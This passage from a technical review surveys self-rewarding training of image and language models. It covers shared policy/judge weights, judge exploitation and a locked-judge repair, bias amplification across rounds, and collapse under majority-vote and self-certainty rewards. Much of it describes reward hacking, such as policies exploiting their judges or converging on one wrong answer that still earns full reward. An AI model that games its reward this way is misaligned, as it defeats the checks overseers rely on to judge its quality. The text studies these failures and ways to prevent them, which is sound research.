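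This is because the labels repeat the judge's own mistakes, as in ordinary self-rewarding. The refresh therefore gives the judge practice on new images but no information about which of its verdicts are wrong. Wolf and colleagues also retrained their judge on new answers, but took the labels from the gold model, and their results improved from round to round. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Chen and Pan did not run a refresh with outside labels for comparison.

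### A locked copy and a few outside scores

Because the failure has two sources, the repair has two main parts. A locked copy of the judge prevents further rewriting, and occasional scores from the outside panel limit exploitation. The full method works as follows:

1. For the first 250 steps, the judge shares the policy's weights and changes with them.
2. At step 250, the method saves a copy of the adapter. This locked copy does the scoring from then on, while the policy continues to learn.
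3. The locked copy scores each latent at four noise levels, from none to 75%, and adds the scores. An image therefore has to fit its prompt in several noisy versions to score well.
4. The shared judge, which no longer sets rewards, also scores the 12 clean latents. Let h be its score for an image minus the locked copy's score. The average of h² over the group, smoothed over time, measures how far the shared judge has drifted.
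5. When drift is high compared with the last 200 steps, the method renders the three images with the largest h and has the panel score them. These scores, converted to a common scale, replace the locked copy's.
6. A fitted line predicts the panel's correction from h. The method applies this correction to the other nine images in the group.

The judge corrupted by training thus serves as a warning signal. In the sixth step the fitted slope stayed negative, so images lost reward if the shared judge had come to overrate them relative to the locked copy. Coverage is the share of images that the panel scores. At a coverage of 1/16, the panel scores three images on about one step in four, and at 1/32, on about one step in eight.

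Locking alone removed 89% of the extra gap that sharing had caused between the judge's score and the panel's. But the panel score still fell by 0.54, about as much as with a judge fixed from the start. The warm-up therefore did not clearly improve outside quality in this comparison, and it lowered the judge's AUC by 0.056. Adding outside scores prevented most of the remaining loss. With a locked judge and coverage of 1/16, the panel score fell by 0.03, whereas with a shared judge it fell by 0.27 even at coverage of 1/4.

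A KL penalty did not achieve the same result. Chen and Pan tried seven strengths with five seeds each, and none of the 35 runs combined a reasonable gain in the judge's score with a stable panel score. A weak penalty allowed exploitation, while a strong one stopped both exploitation and learning. All of these runs used the shared judge, so the study doesn't show what a penalty would do with a locked judge.

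The next table compares the full method with two alternatives that use an external judge to score every image. One uses the panel, and the other uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate model that checks whether the finished image matches the prompt. Show-o2 is a second image generator with a different architecture. Each cell gives the GenEval score, then the DPG-Bench score.

| Training | Coverage | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
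|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 49.5 / 76.9 | 73.0 / 85.0 |
| Locked judge only | 0 | 44.9 / 74.5 | 69.4 / 82.1 |
| Full method | 1/32 | 57.5 / 80.1 | 77.4 / 86.1 |
| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 / 81.3 | 79.2 / 86.5 |
| Panel on every image | 1 | 51.5 / 77.8 | 74.3 / 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on every image | 1 | 56.0 / 79.0 | 76.8 / 85.9 |

At 1/16, the full method beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both benchmarks and both generators, and all four confidence intervals excluded zero. At 1/32, it still scored higher in every case, but three of the four differences were within the margin of error. On Scale-RAE, a training step took 2.9 seconds at 1/16 and 10.4 seconds when Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored everything.

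Most of the improvement came from the outside scores. Adding them to the locked judge at 1/16, on a fixed schedule and without the noisy versions, raised GenEval on Scale-RAE from 44.9 to 54.4. Scoring at several noise levels raised it to 58.5, and using drift to place the outside scores and spread their corrections added the last 1.7 points. Using drift helped more when outside scores were scarce, adding 3.4 points at 1/64 but only 0.2 at 1/4.

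### The outside panel is a learned judge too

More outside scoring did not always help. In the version without noise levels, GenEval peaked at 54.4 when the panel scored 1/16 of the images, then fell to 53.1 at 1/4 and 51.5 when it scored all of them. With every image scored, the panel score rose by 1.39. This looks like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, with the panel as the exploited judge. Under the full method at 1/16, the panel score rose by only 0.34, so in this range scoring fewer images may also limit how far the panel is exploited.

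The panel is independent of the generator's weights, but it is far from a measure of truth, since it agreed with the human majority on only 76% of the image pairs where the raters had one. Agreement was similar on the two benchmarks. The human ratings are better evidence for the repair. On Scale-RAE, raters judged the full method's images more faithful than those of the policy trained with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 61% of decided votes.

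Text experiments have the same difficulty when the outside evidence is another language model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, and warns that the stronger one is not ground truth either. It tracks how the gap between their scores changes, reasoning that a constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. That is true of a judge that always scores answers two points too high. But a judge that overrates only long answers becomes more biased on average as the policy's answers get longer, and if both judges do this, the gap may stay small while quality falls.

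### Comparable experiments with language models

The stop-gradient argument applies to any language model that grades with trainable weights it also uses to write, because it doesn't depend on images. It is much less certain how much this sharing harms text models. Chen and Pan expect the locked copy and the drift-triggered scoring to work for models that generate text-like sequences, because both need only one score per answer, but they did not test this. Scoring at several noise levels would need a substitute, such as grading partial answers, which they also did not test.

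Exploitation in text doesn't require shared weights, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same pattern as Zhou with separate, frozen judges. The existing language-model experiments don't isolate the effect of rewriting the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a judge, as in Chen and Pan's fixed condition, but has no matching run in which the copy changes with the policy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own grading with Auto-J in temporal self-rewarding, they changed too much at once, because Auto-J also had different training.

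The most direct comparison favours using one model as both policy and judge. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in both roles in a single GRPO run. The model writes eight answers to an open-ended prompt, scores them together and learns from those scores. In the same batches, it solves problems with known answers and ranks answers from preference datasets, with a reward for how closely its ranking matches the recorded one. For the first 100 steps it trains only on these two kinds of data, so that it learns to judge before it learns from its own scores. The trained model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, against 42.2 for a policy trained with a separate, frozen judge of the same generative type, and averaged three points higher on mathematics benchmarks.

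But the shared judge kept learning from outside preference labels while the separate judge stayed frozen, so the comparison mixes the effect of sharing with the effect of continued training. The RewardBench accuracy of Lu and colleagues' judges shows how much the labels matter.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Self-graded prompts and reasoning problems, no preference labels | 62.4 |
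| Self-graded prompts and preference labels | 84.7 |
| Preference labels and reasoning problems, no self-graded prompts | 85.2 |
| Separate judge, preference labels only | 83.6 |

The paper's main claim, that the shared judge became better than the separate one, is based on the score of 85.2, which comes from a run where the model never rewarded its own answers. The score was almost as high when the model did grade its own answers, so outside labels seem able to keep a shared judge accurate while the policy trains. Without outside labels, the judge still ended slightly above its starting point, unlike the judge in Scale-RAE, but an untrained base model may improve just by learning to follow the grading instructions. Like the probe of 300 prompts, RewardBench can reveal rewriting but not exploitation.

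In some designs, the policy and the judge share weights, but the policy's reward never depends on the judge's verdicts. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers that match an answer key, then reuses the graded answers to teach the same model to judge and correct its work. The loop that damaged Scale-RAE can't form here, because a worse judge would not change the reward. The SPARK vision-language model averaged 58.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.2% for GRPO alone.

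When the policy and judge share weights, training for the judge's role can also change the policy in unwanted ways. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) adapted SPARK to Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and computed the reward by running the code. One run used GRPO alone, and a second also trained the same adapter to compare programs and repair faulty ones. After five iterations, the second run's policy had a KL divergence of 0.082 from the original model, about 34 times that of the GRPO-only policy, despite a stronger KL penalty. It solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark it had not trained on, while the GRPO-only policy solved 79.6%, the same as before training.

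Each condition had only one seed, and the difference is about four of HumanEval's 164 problems. The training loss also weighted repair twenty times as heavily as comparison, so judging may have had little effect on the drift. One iteration later, the second policy passed more of its training problems than at any earlier point but still scored lower on HumanEval than it had at the start.

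## When a bias grows from round to round

A bias here is a systematic preference for something other than quality, such as length, a tone or a brand name. A judge has a length bias if it scores long answers higher than they deserve. It passes the bias on if the policy learns to write longer answers. The bias amplifies if the policy's preference for length keeps growing beyond its starting size in later rounds. That growth may level off or continue without limit.

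### A one-line model

A simple equation separates settling from running away:

next bias = gain × present bias + constant push.

Let the bias be the extra share of answers, in percentage points, that show some trait that doesn't make them better. The push is the amount each round adds regardless of how large the bias already is, for example because a fixed judge gives answers with the trait higher scores. The gain is the part of the next round's bias that depends on the current bias. It includes what the policy's weights carry over and any change that the policy's answers cause in the judge.

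The table starts from a bias of 2 points, with a push of 4 points per round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Gain 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 42.6 | 67.9 | 100 (limit) |

With a gain of 0.5, the bias settles at push/(1 − gain), which is 8 points. It quadruples before settling, so several rounds of growth don't prove that a bias will keep growing. With a gain of 1.5, each increase is 1.5 times the previous one, until every answer shows the trait. With a gain of exactly 1, the bias grows by 4 points per round until every answer shows the trait.

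If the gain and the push stay constant, three successive measurements are enough to estimate the gain, which is the latest increase divided by the one before it. In the first row, 1.5/3 gives 0.5. A better method is to start two runs with different amounts of bias and train both for one round in the same way. The gain is then the difference in bias between the runs after the round divided by the difference before it, because the push cancels out. Both methods need a measure of bias that doesn't come from the judge, and several random seeds, since dividing one small difference by another magnifies noise.

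A gain estimated from three measurements can be misleading, as answer lengths from earlier self-rewarding experiments show. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, answers grew by 460 characters and then by 1,000, a gain of 2.2. But the second round used nearly twice as many preference pairs, so the push probably changed too. In Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned Mistral model, answers grew by 367, 530 and then 425 characters. The first two increases give a gain of 1.4, which suggests runaway growth, while the last two give 0.8, which suggests settling.

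### Preference for familiar text

One possible source of feedback is a judge's preference for its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked this self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text, but they didn't compare the models' verdicts with human ones. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri made that comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models.

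The measure uses pairs of answers in which one is the judge's own. It is the judge's rate of agreement with people who preferred its answer, minus its rate of agreement with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human verdicts in its favour and 42.5% of those against it. The difference of 0.52 was the largest among eight models. Three models had negative values, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

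Comparing verdicts in this way controls for quality only partly, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and that people and an unbiased judge each identify the better answer 90% of the time, independently. When people prefer the model's answer, the judge agrees 89% of the time. When they prefer the other answer, half of their verdicts are mistakes, so the judge agrees only 50% of the time. The measure is then 0.39 even though the judge has no self-preference, so 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's bias.

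Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. Most of the judges that Wataoka and colleagues examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not they had written the answers themselves. Self-preference may therefore be largely a preference for familiar text, although the researchers could not test this on GPT-4 because its perplexities were unavailable. If this explanation is right, using the same weights for the judge and the model being trained should create feedback, because training on the answers the judge favours makes such answers more familiar to it in the next round. A separate judge with fixed weights would have the same preference in every round.

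### Ten rounds of revision without training

Self-bias can increase even when no weights change. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, criticised and revised their own answers up to ten times. A model kept a revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Translations were scored from −25 to 0, and the bias was the model's score minus the true score. The table shows the bias for Yoruba-to-English translations, using a human rater's scores as the true scores.

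| Model | Before revision | After ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

According to the human rater, the translations did not measurably improve, so the bias grew because the models gave themselves higher scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest increase, but it was already close to the maximum of 25.

The rule for keeping revisions explains much of this growth. Since a model only accepts a version that it scores higher, its recorded score can't fall, and the bias rises unless true quality rises as much. Selection can also inflate scores in a single step. When Llama 2 7B generated candidate translations and kept the one it scored highest, its bias was 8.8 with one candidate, 14.1 with four, 19.8 with eight and 20.9 with 32. This test had no repeated rounds, so a rising self-bias is not by itself evidence of a gain above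 1.

Style also contributed to the bias. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini to paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models overrated them more. Bias was lower and the translations improved when an outside model with access to a reference translation supplied the criticism. Larger models were also more resistant to bias growth. The bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth revision, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

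### The self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied a loop in which the weights do change. Their main example rewards each answer that matches the majority of the policy's own answers to the same question. They measure three components of the resulting bias:

- **Noise** is the average absolute difference between the reward an answer receives and the reward it should receive.
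- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward used in training and the one that the policy's own answers alone would produce. At 1, the policy fully determines its own reward.
- **Skew** compares reward wrongly withheld from correct answers with reward wrongly given to incorrect ones. It is the ratio of the two, minus the ratio expected if both kinds of answer had the same error rate. A negative value means that the loop rewards too much.

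Suppose the policy answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times, giving 418 five times, the correct 408 twice and 398 once. A majority reward gives 1 to each 418 and 0 to the other answers. Seven of the eight rewards are wrong, so the noise is 0.88. Rewarding each answer by its share of the votes reduces the noise to 0.59, but 418 still earns the most. The coupling is 1 in both cases, and the update makes a majority for 418 more likely next time.

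Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems with rewards of this kind. Noise accumulated, increasingly as unearned reward, while accuracy levelled off. They then used an answer key to correct some of the errors during training. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Correcting a random 10% of the unearned rewards raised this to 66.6%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every reward wrongly withheld from a correct answer raised it to only 74.8%. Part of the difference may be because unearned rewards are more common in this loop, but they did more damage even in a separate test that held total noise constant.

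The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), reduces the coupling:

1. Several copies of the policy train on different questions, and the method pools their answers to each question.
2. The reward combines a majority vote over the pool with each answer's share of the votes. The majority vote counts for more when the pool is more confident.
3. When confidence is low, the method trains on fewer examples of the majority answer.
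4. After training, it merges the copies into one model.

The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on the arithmetic problems, using four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Source of reward | Mathematics benchmarks | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| Policy's own majority | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Best competing self-reward method | 35.3% | 60.4% |
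| RLER | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 93.2% |

The paper's headline figures are that RLER did 6.2% better than the best competitor and 3.6% worse than training on true labels. These are relative differences on the benchmarks, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. RLER achieved 89% of the improvement that true labels gave on the benchmarks, but only 58% on arithmetic problems, which the researchers generated themselves so that the model could not have memorised them.

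Most of the benefit on arithmetic came from pooling. Using the pool's majority answer instead of a single policy's raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the other components added 3.9 points. But the copies start from the same weights, and pooling can't remove an error they share. On the mathematics data, 40% of the way through training, the pooled majority was 4.9 points more accurate than the average copy. By the end, the difference was 2.1 points.

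### Traits passed from model to model

If training on a model's own outputs were enough to cause runaway growth, a small trait should become stronger with each generation. Ren and colleagues (2024) gave some theoretical reason to expect this. They proved in an idealised Bayesian model that repeated training amplifies a model's initial biases, and supported the result with a DPO experiment on answer length.

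Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the idea on seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they called "bliss". (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first trained a model on a small set of examples of the trait, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 prompts. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

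In the supervised experiments, each generation normally started from the original model and learned to imitate the previous generation. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 generations without growing. Amplification occurred mainly with very small datasets and was fragile. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples but faded when the researchers added two more examples. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents instead of chat answers.

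Roe and colleagues also repeated supervised runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the first trained model, but in only one of 170 runs that retrained that model too. Chance probably explains some of the original cases, because a few dozen answers are a noisy sample of a model's behaviour. It can't easily explain the growth of hopelessness, which recurred in 20 of 30 standard runs that reused the first trained model.

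DPO amplified traits much more reliably. In these runs, each generation continued from the latest weights and learned to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. Amplification almost disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model. It remained in only one configuration, where it stopped after the second generation.

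In the one-line model, continuing from the latest weights keeps the gain near 1, and the comparison with older answers adds a push in every round. The KL penalty doesn't prevent the drift, because the researchers reset the reference model to the latest weights each time. But keeping the weights was not enough on its own, since a single model trained repeatedly on its own documents, without preference pairs, showed no amplification.

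In these DPO runs, the researchers decided in advance that the newest model's answers would win, to imitate users who always prefer them, instead of having a judge choose. The runs therefore show what happens when that preference is constant, but not whether a real judge would keep favoring the newest model's answers.

Stronger traits also tended to make the models less coherent. In one supervised model, the "lucky" trait grew so strong that its answers were mostly emoji. Models trained with continual DPO wrote much shorter sentences but kept fairly high coherence scores, so an ordinary quality check might miss the change.

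### Iterated RLHF with a planted bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested whether retraining the judge would stop a bias from growing. They built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", which appeared in 19% of its answers overall. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality and, in a separate check, did not favour the word. In each of five rounds, they retrained the reward model on all the rankings so far, including new rankings of answers from the previous round's best policy, and restarted the policy from its initial weights.

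In the first three rounds, the keyword spread to nearly every answer. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and largely stopped spreading in the fifth. But quality, measured by win rate against the initial policy, also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

The preference data explain why. Once the best policy used the keyword in nearly every answer, both answers in most new pairs contained it. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns little about the keyword from such pairs, because its training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. From the first round to the fifth, the share of pairs with the keyword only in the preferred answer fell from 41.2% to 16.9%.

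The number of these pairs still rose, from about 2,110 to 2,590, because the dataset tripled from 5,120 pairs to 15,360. Only about six pairs in any round had the keyword in the rejected answer alone. The new data diluted the evidence in favour of the keyword without adding evidence against it. GPT-4.1's rankings came from outside the loop, but they could not separate the keyword from the quality that accompanied it.

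### When growth continues

Bias most clearly kept growing when the policy kept its latest weights and each new comparison still favoured more of the trait. If the policy is restarted, the bias has to pass through the training data again, which preserved or weakened it in most of Roe and colleagues' runs. Restarting protects less when a single round is long enough to take the trait to its limit, as in the first three rounds of Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

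Growth also slows when the comparisons stop favouring more of the trait. This can happen when labels separate the trait from quality, or when they are softer, like CREAM's, which give each preference a finite stopping point. Otherwise, growth may continue until nearly every answer has the trait or the policy collapses to one output. A flat bias curve can therefore mean either that the gain is below 1 or that the bias has no room left to grow. Another run that starts with a smaller bias would help distinguish the two. If the increases shrink from round to round well before the limit, the bias is settling. If they get larger, its growth is accelerating.

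## How training collapses when the reward is the model's own agreement or confidence

When Tan and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, accuracy levelled off. In longer runs with this kind of reward, accuracy can fall to zero. The model's answers can also lose their diversity, and the reward can stop giving any signal to learn from. These three losses often occur together, but each can occur alone.

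### Ten answers to one problem

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times, giving 418 six times, the correct 408 three times and 398 once. Under GRPO, a majority-vote reward gives each 418 an advantage of +0.82 and each of the other answers −1.22, so the update penalizes each correct answer as much as the 398.

| Ten answers | Average reward | Accuracy | Different answers | Learning signal |
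|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six 418, three 408, one 398 | 0.6 | 30% | 3 | Yes |
| Ten 418 | 1 | 0% | 1 | None |
| Ten 408 | 1 | 100% | 1 | None |

When the reward is agreement, ten identical wrong answers receive the same reward as ten identical correct ones. Both groups provide GRPO with no training signal, because it relies on differences in reward within a group. Once the model always gives the wrong answer 418, further training on this problem can't correct it.

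*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly the majority answer's share grows if the same answer stays in the majority. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If each round fully optimises the policy and the next round uses the result as its reference model, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by exp(1/β) each round, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 1, the share of 418 would rise from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97%. Real updates are smaller, so the rise takes longer. With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty would stop the rise at 80%, but few runs use such a strong penalty. At β = 0.001, the limit is practically 100%.

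The reward only compares answers to the same problem, so a model that answers 0 to every problem earns full reward, just like a model that solves them all.

Certainty rewards can be computed without comparing final answers. Self-certainty, a common version, is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over all possible tokens to the model's own next-token probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The score has no maximum, so the model can always raise it by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right.

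### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers per problem. They used three sets of mathematics problems and tested the model on separate competition problems. Accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level with each set. On two of the sets, training on majority votes did about as well as training on the true answers.

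On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps to about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. Training for more than two passes through MATH, one of the other sets, led to a similar collapse.

The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped when accuracy fell. The model now wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. Because the text before the answer remained highly varied, someone tracking only token entropy could have missed the collapse.

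The same reward did much less harm when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems of a single competition. The model settled on one response per problem for nearly all of them, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model reached a stable majority on each problem, which removed the learning signal, before it could learn a common answer to all of them.

They also tried three ways to avoid collapse on DAPO:

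- **Stopping early.** True answers for 1% of the problems were enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set.
- **Fixing the votes.** Taking the majority answers once, from the starting model, gave similar accuracy with much more stable training. The labels contained the starting model's errors but no longer changed with the policy. (A slow copy is a compromise between fixed and constantly updated labels.)
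- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third considerably delayed collapse. The researchers could select these problems without an answer key, by how often the majority answer occurred.

### How collapse varies between models and rewards

In similar experiments, He and colleagues tested five rewards based on agreement or certainty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Changing the training settings mostly affected how soon accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

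To see what a model learns from a reward for low entropy, researchers trained one separately on each of 25 problems. Its most likely answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in what was already its most likely answer.

Even so, training on wrong answers can help a model solve other problems. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. But the model had also learned to solve those two when trained on them directly, so the result shows that such transfer is possible, not that it is common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) adds that gains from training without labels can also come from spurious rewards or contaminated data, and says it is still unsettled when such training works.

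Whether training collapses also depends on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that in long runs with majority voting as the reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable, and only on mathematics problems. With self-certainty as the reward, even this model collapsed after about 200 steps.

Each reward can also be exploited in its own way. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer makes answers very short, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy leads to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. The paper's remedy, which uses reworded versions of each question, was more stable than ordinary voting,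 but a model's answers would still agree perfectly if it answered 0 to every version.

### Two rewards and a penalty on a few tokens

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, combined agreement with self-certainty, hoping that each reward would limit exploitation of the other. The policy wrote seven answers to each problem, and the agreement reward was the share of these that gave the same final answer. The method normalised the two rewards separately before adding them, because self-certainty would otherwise have dominated the update.

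The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on a different set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 75.0% | 0.0% (step 280) |
| Self-certainty only | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Both | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| Both, with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 64.9% |
| True answers | 74.9% | 73.2% |

Used alone, the two rewards failed in opposite ways. When the reward was self-certainty, token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats in the first 60 steps, and responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. When the reward was agreement, entropy rose and responses grew longer while the final answers converged. Accuracy dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140.

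Using both rewards delayed the collapse by about 100 steps compared with agreement alone. But between steps 240 and 260, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1%, and the answers became short templates.

The regulariser that prevented this, KL-Cov, acts on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. For each token in a batch, it computes

(log probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average).

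The product is large when a likely token appears in a well-rewarded answer or an unlikely token appears in a poorly rewarded one. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely, which concentrates the policy on tokens that were already likely. KL-Cov selects the 2% of tokens with the largest products and penalises any change in their log probability, while training on the other 98% as usual.

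Every run already had an ordinary KL penalty, so that penalty alone was not enough to prevent collapse. KL-Cov worked at all three strengths tested, from 0.0005 to 0.1, at least up to step 280. When self-certainty was the only reward, KL-Cov doubled accuracy at step 160, but accuracy was below 1% after step 200. The stable result therefore needed both rewards as well as KL-Cov.

Each configuration was run only once, and the protected model still lost 8 points from its peak. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the two rewards without KL-Cov still reached 80.4% on GSM8K at step 340, about the same as with KL-Cov. But on the harder MATH500, accuracy was 47.4% without KL-Cov and 62.2% with it.

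Under the same answer format, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.7%, so much of its early gain probably came from learning to present answers that the checker could read. The collapse affected more than the model's most common answer. After self-certainty training, a 7-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each GSM8K problem, and the checker accepted none of them. The same reward caused a slower decline in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from 76.0% to 61.5%, similar to what He and colleagues had found with that model.

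### Why the number of problems matters

He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Their theory treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain this difference or why the answers to all problems become the same. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause is coupling between problems, which share the model's weights, so that learning one answer also changes the others.

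In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ affects only that problem and v affects them all. In a language model, v could be a general preference for a particular number. The coupling strength λ determines how much v matters.

If p is the probability of + and the majority comes from three samples, training moves the log odds at an average rate proportional to

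F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves towards its current majority. Adding the effect of the shared part gives

change in zᵢ = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems),

with η the learning rate. The first term shrinks as N grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second doesn't, because every problem contributes to v.

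If half the problems lean towards + and half equally strongly towards −, the second term is zero. But random sampling soon pushes v slightly, say towards +. As long as p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, F increases with p, so this push strengthens the movement of the + problems and weakens that of the − problems, which pushes v further towards +. Once the model is more confident than this, the effect reverses and the shared push dies away.

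Collapse thus depends on whether the shared push grows large enough before the individual problems become confident. With more problems, each takes longer to become confident, so the push has more time to grow. Its total amplification is

Λ = λ²N × log(0.096/F₀),

where F₀ is the initial size of F and 0.096 is its maximum. A small push grows by a factor of about exp(Λ). In the simulations, half the runs collapsed when Λ was near 2.6, which corresponds to roughly 14-fold growth.

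Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answer to each problem 62% of the time. The logarithm is then 0.51, and Λ reaches the threshold at about 510 problems. In the simulations, the critical number was 536. With many more problems than that, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance when there are two answers. Doubling λ would cut the critical number to less than a quarter.

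Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed in these simulations. Training changed none of their answers in any of the 18 settings, even when Ding trained some of the models ten times longer. Accuracy stayed at 80%, so training didn't correct the wrong answers.

Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. A version that could not shift every answer in the same direction collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared shift back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the coupling causes the collapse, at least in these networks.

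The numerical threshold worked less well. One confident network had a predicted amplification of almost zero but collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A simulator calibrated to each starting network predicted the usual outcome in 71% of cases, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. The predictions were off partly because the coupling changes as the network learns.

| Finding | Simulation | Small Transformer | Pretrained language models |
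|---|---|---|---|
| Larger problem sets are riskier | Yes | Yes, in the ordinary version | Yes, in He and colleagues' runs |
| Threshold near 2.6 | Yes | Unreliable | Not tested |
| Confident models don't collapse | Yes | Some do | Not tested directly |

The simulated critical number of 536 is close to the range He and colleagues found, but this is not evidence for the theory, because the number depends on the chosen value of λ. Shafayat and colleagues' result with easier problems fits the theory better, though their easier set was also smaller, so confidence may not be the only reason for their success.

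Diverse answers don't guarantee accuracy. Ding tried to fix the collapse by adding a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. With a large enough weight on this reward, none of 24 Transformer runs converged on a single answer. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the networks confidently followed an arbitrary rule that gave both answers equally often.

### When the model also writes the problems

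In self-play, a model both writes and solves the problems, so training also changes the questions on which it rewards itself. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and added it to the training data only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

The solver's reward was either correctness, checked against the program's real output, or agreement among its 16 answers. The model also earned reward for writing difficult problems, based on either the real output or the output it had claimed when writing the program. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid expression evaluates to a single integer.

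| Solver's reward | Filter | Python (start: 14%) | Artificial language (start: 53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correctness | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

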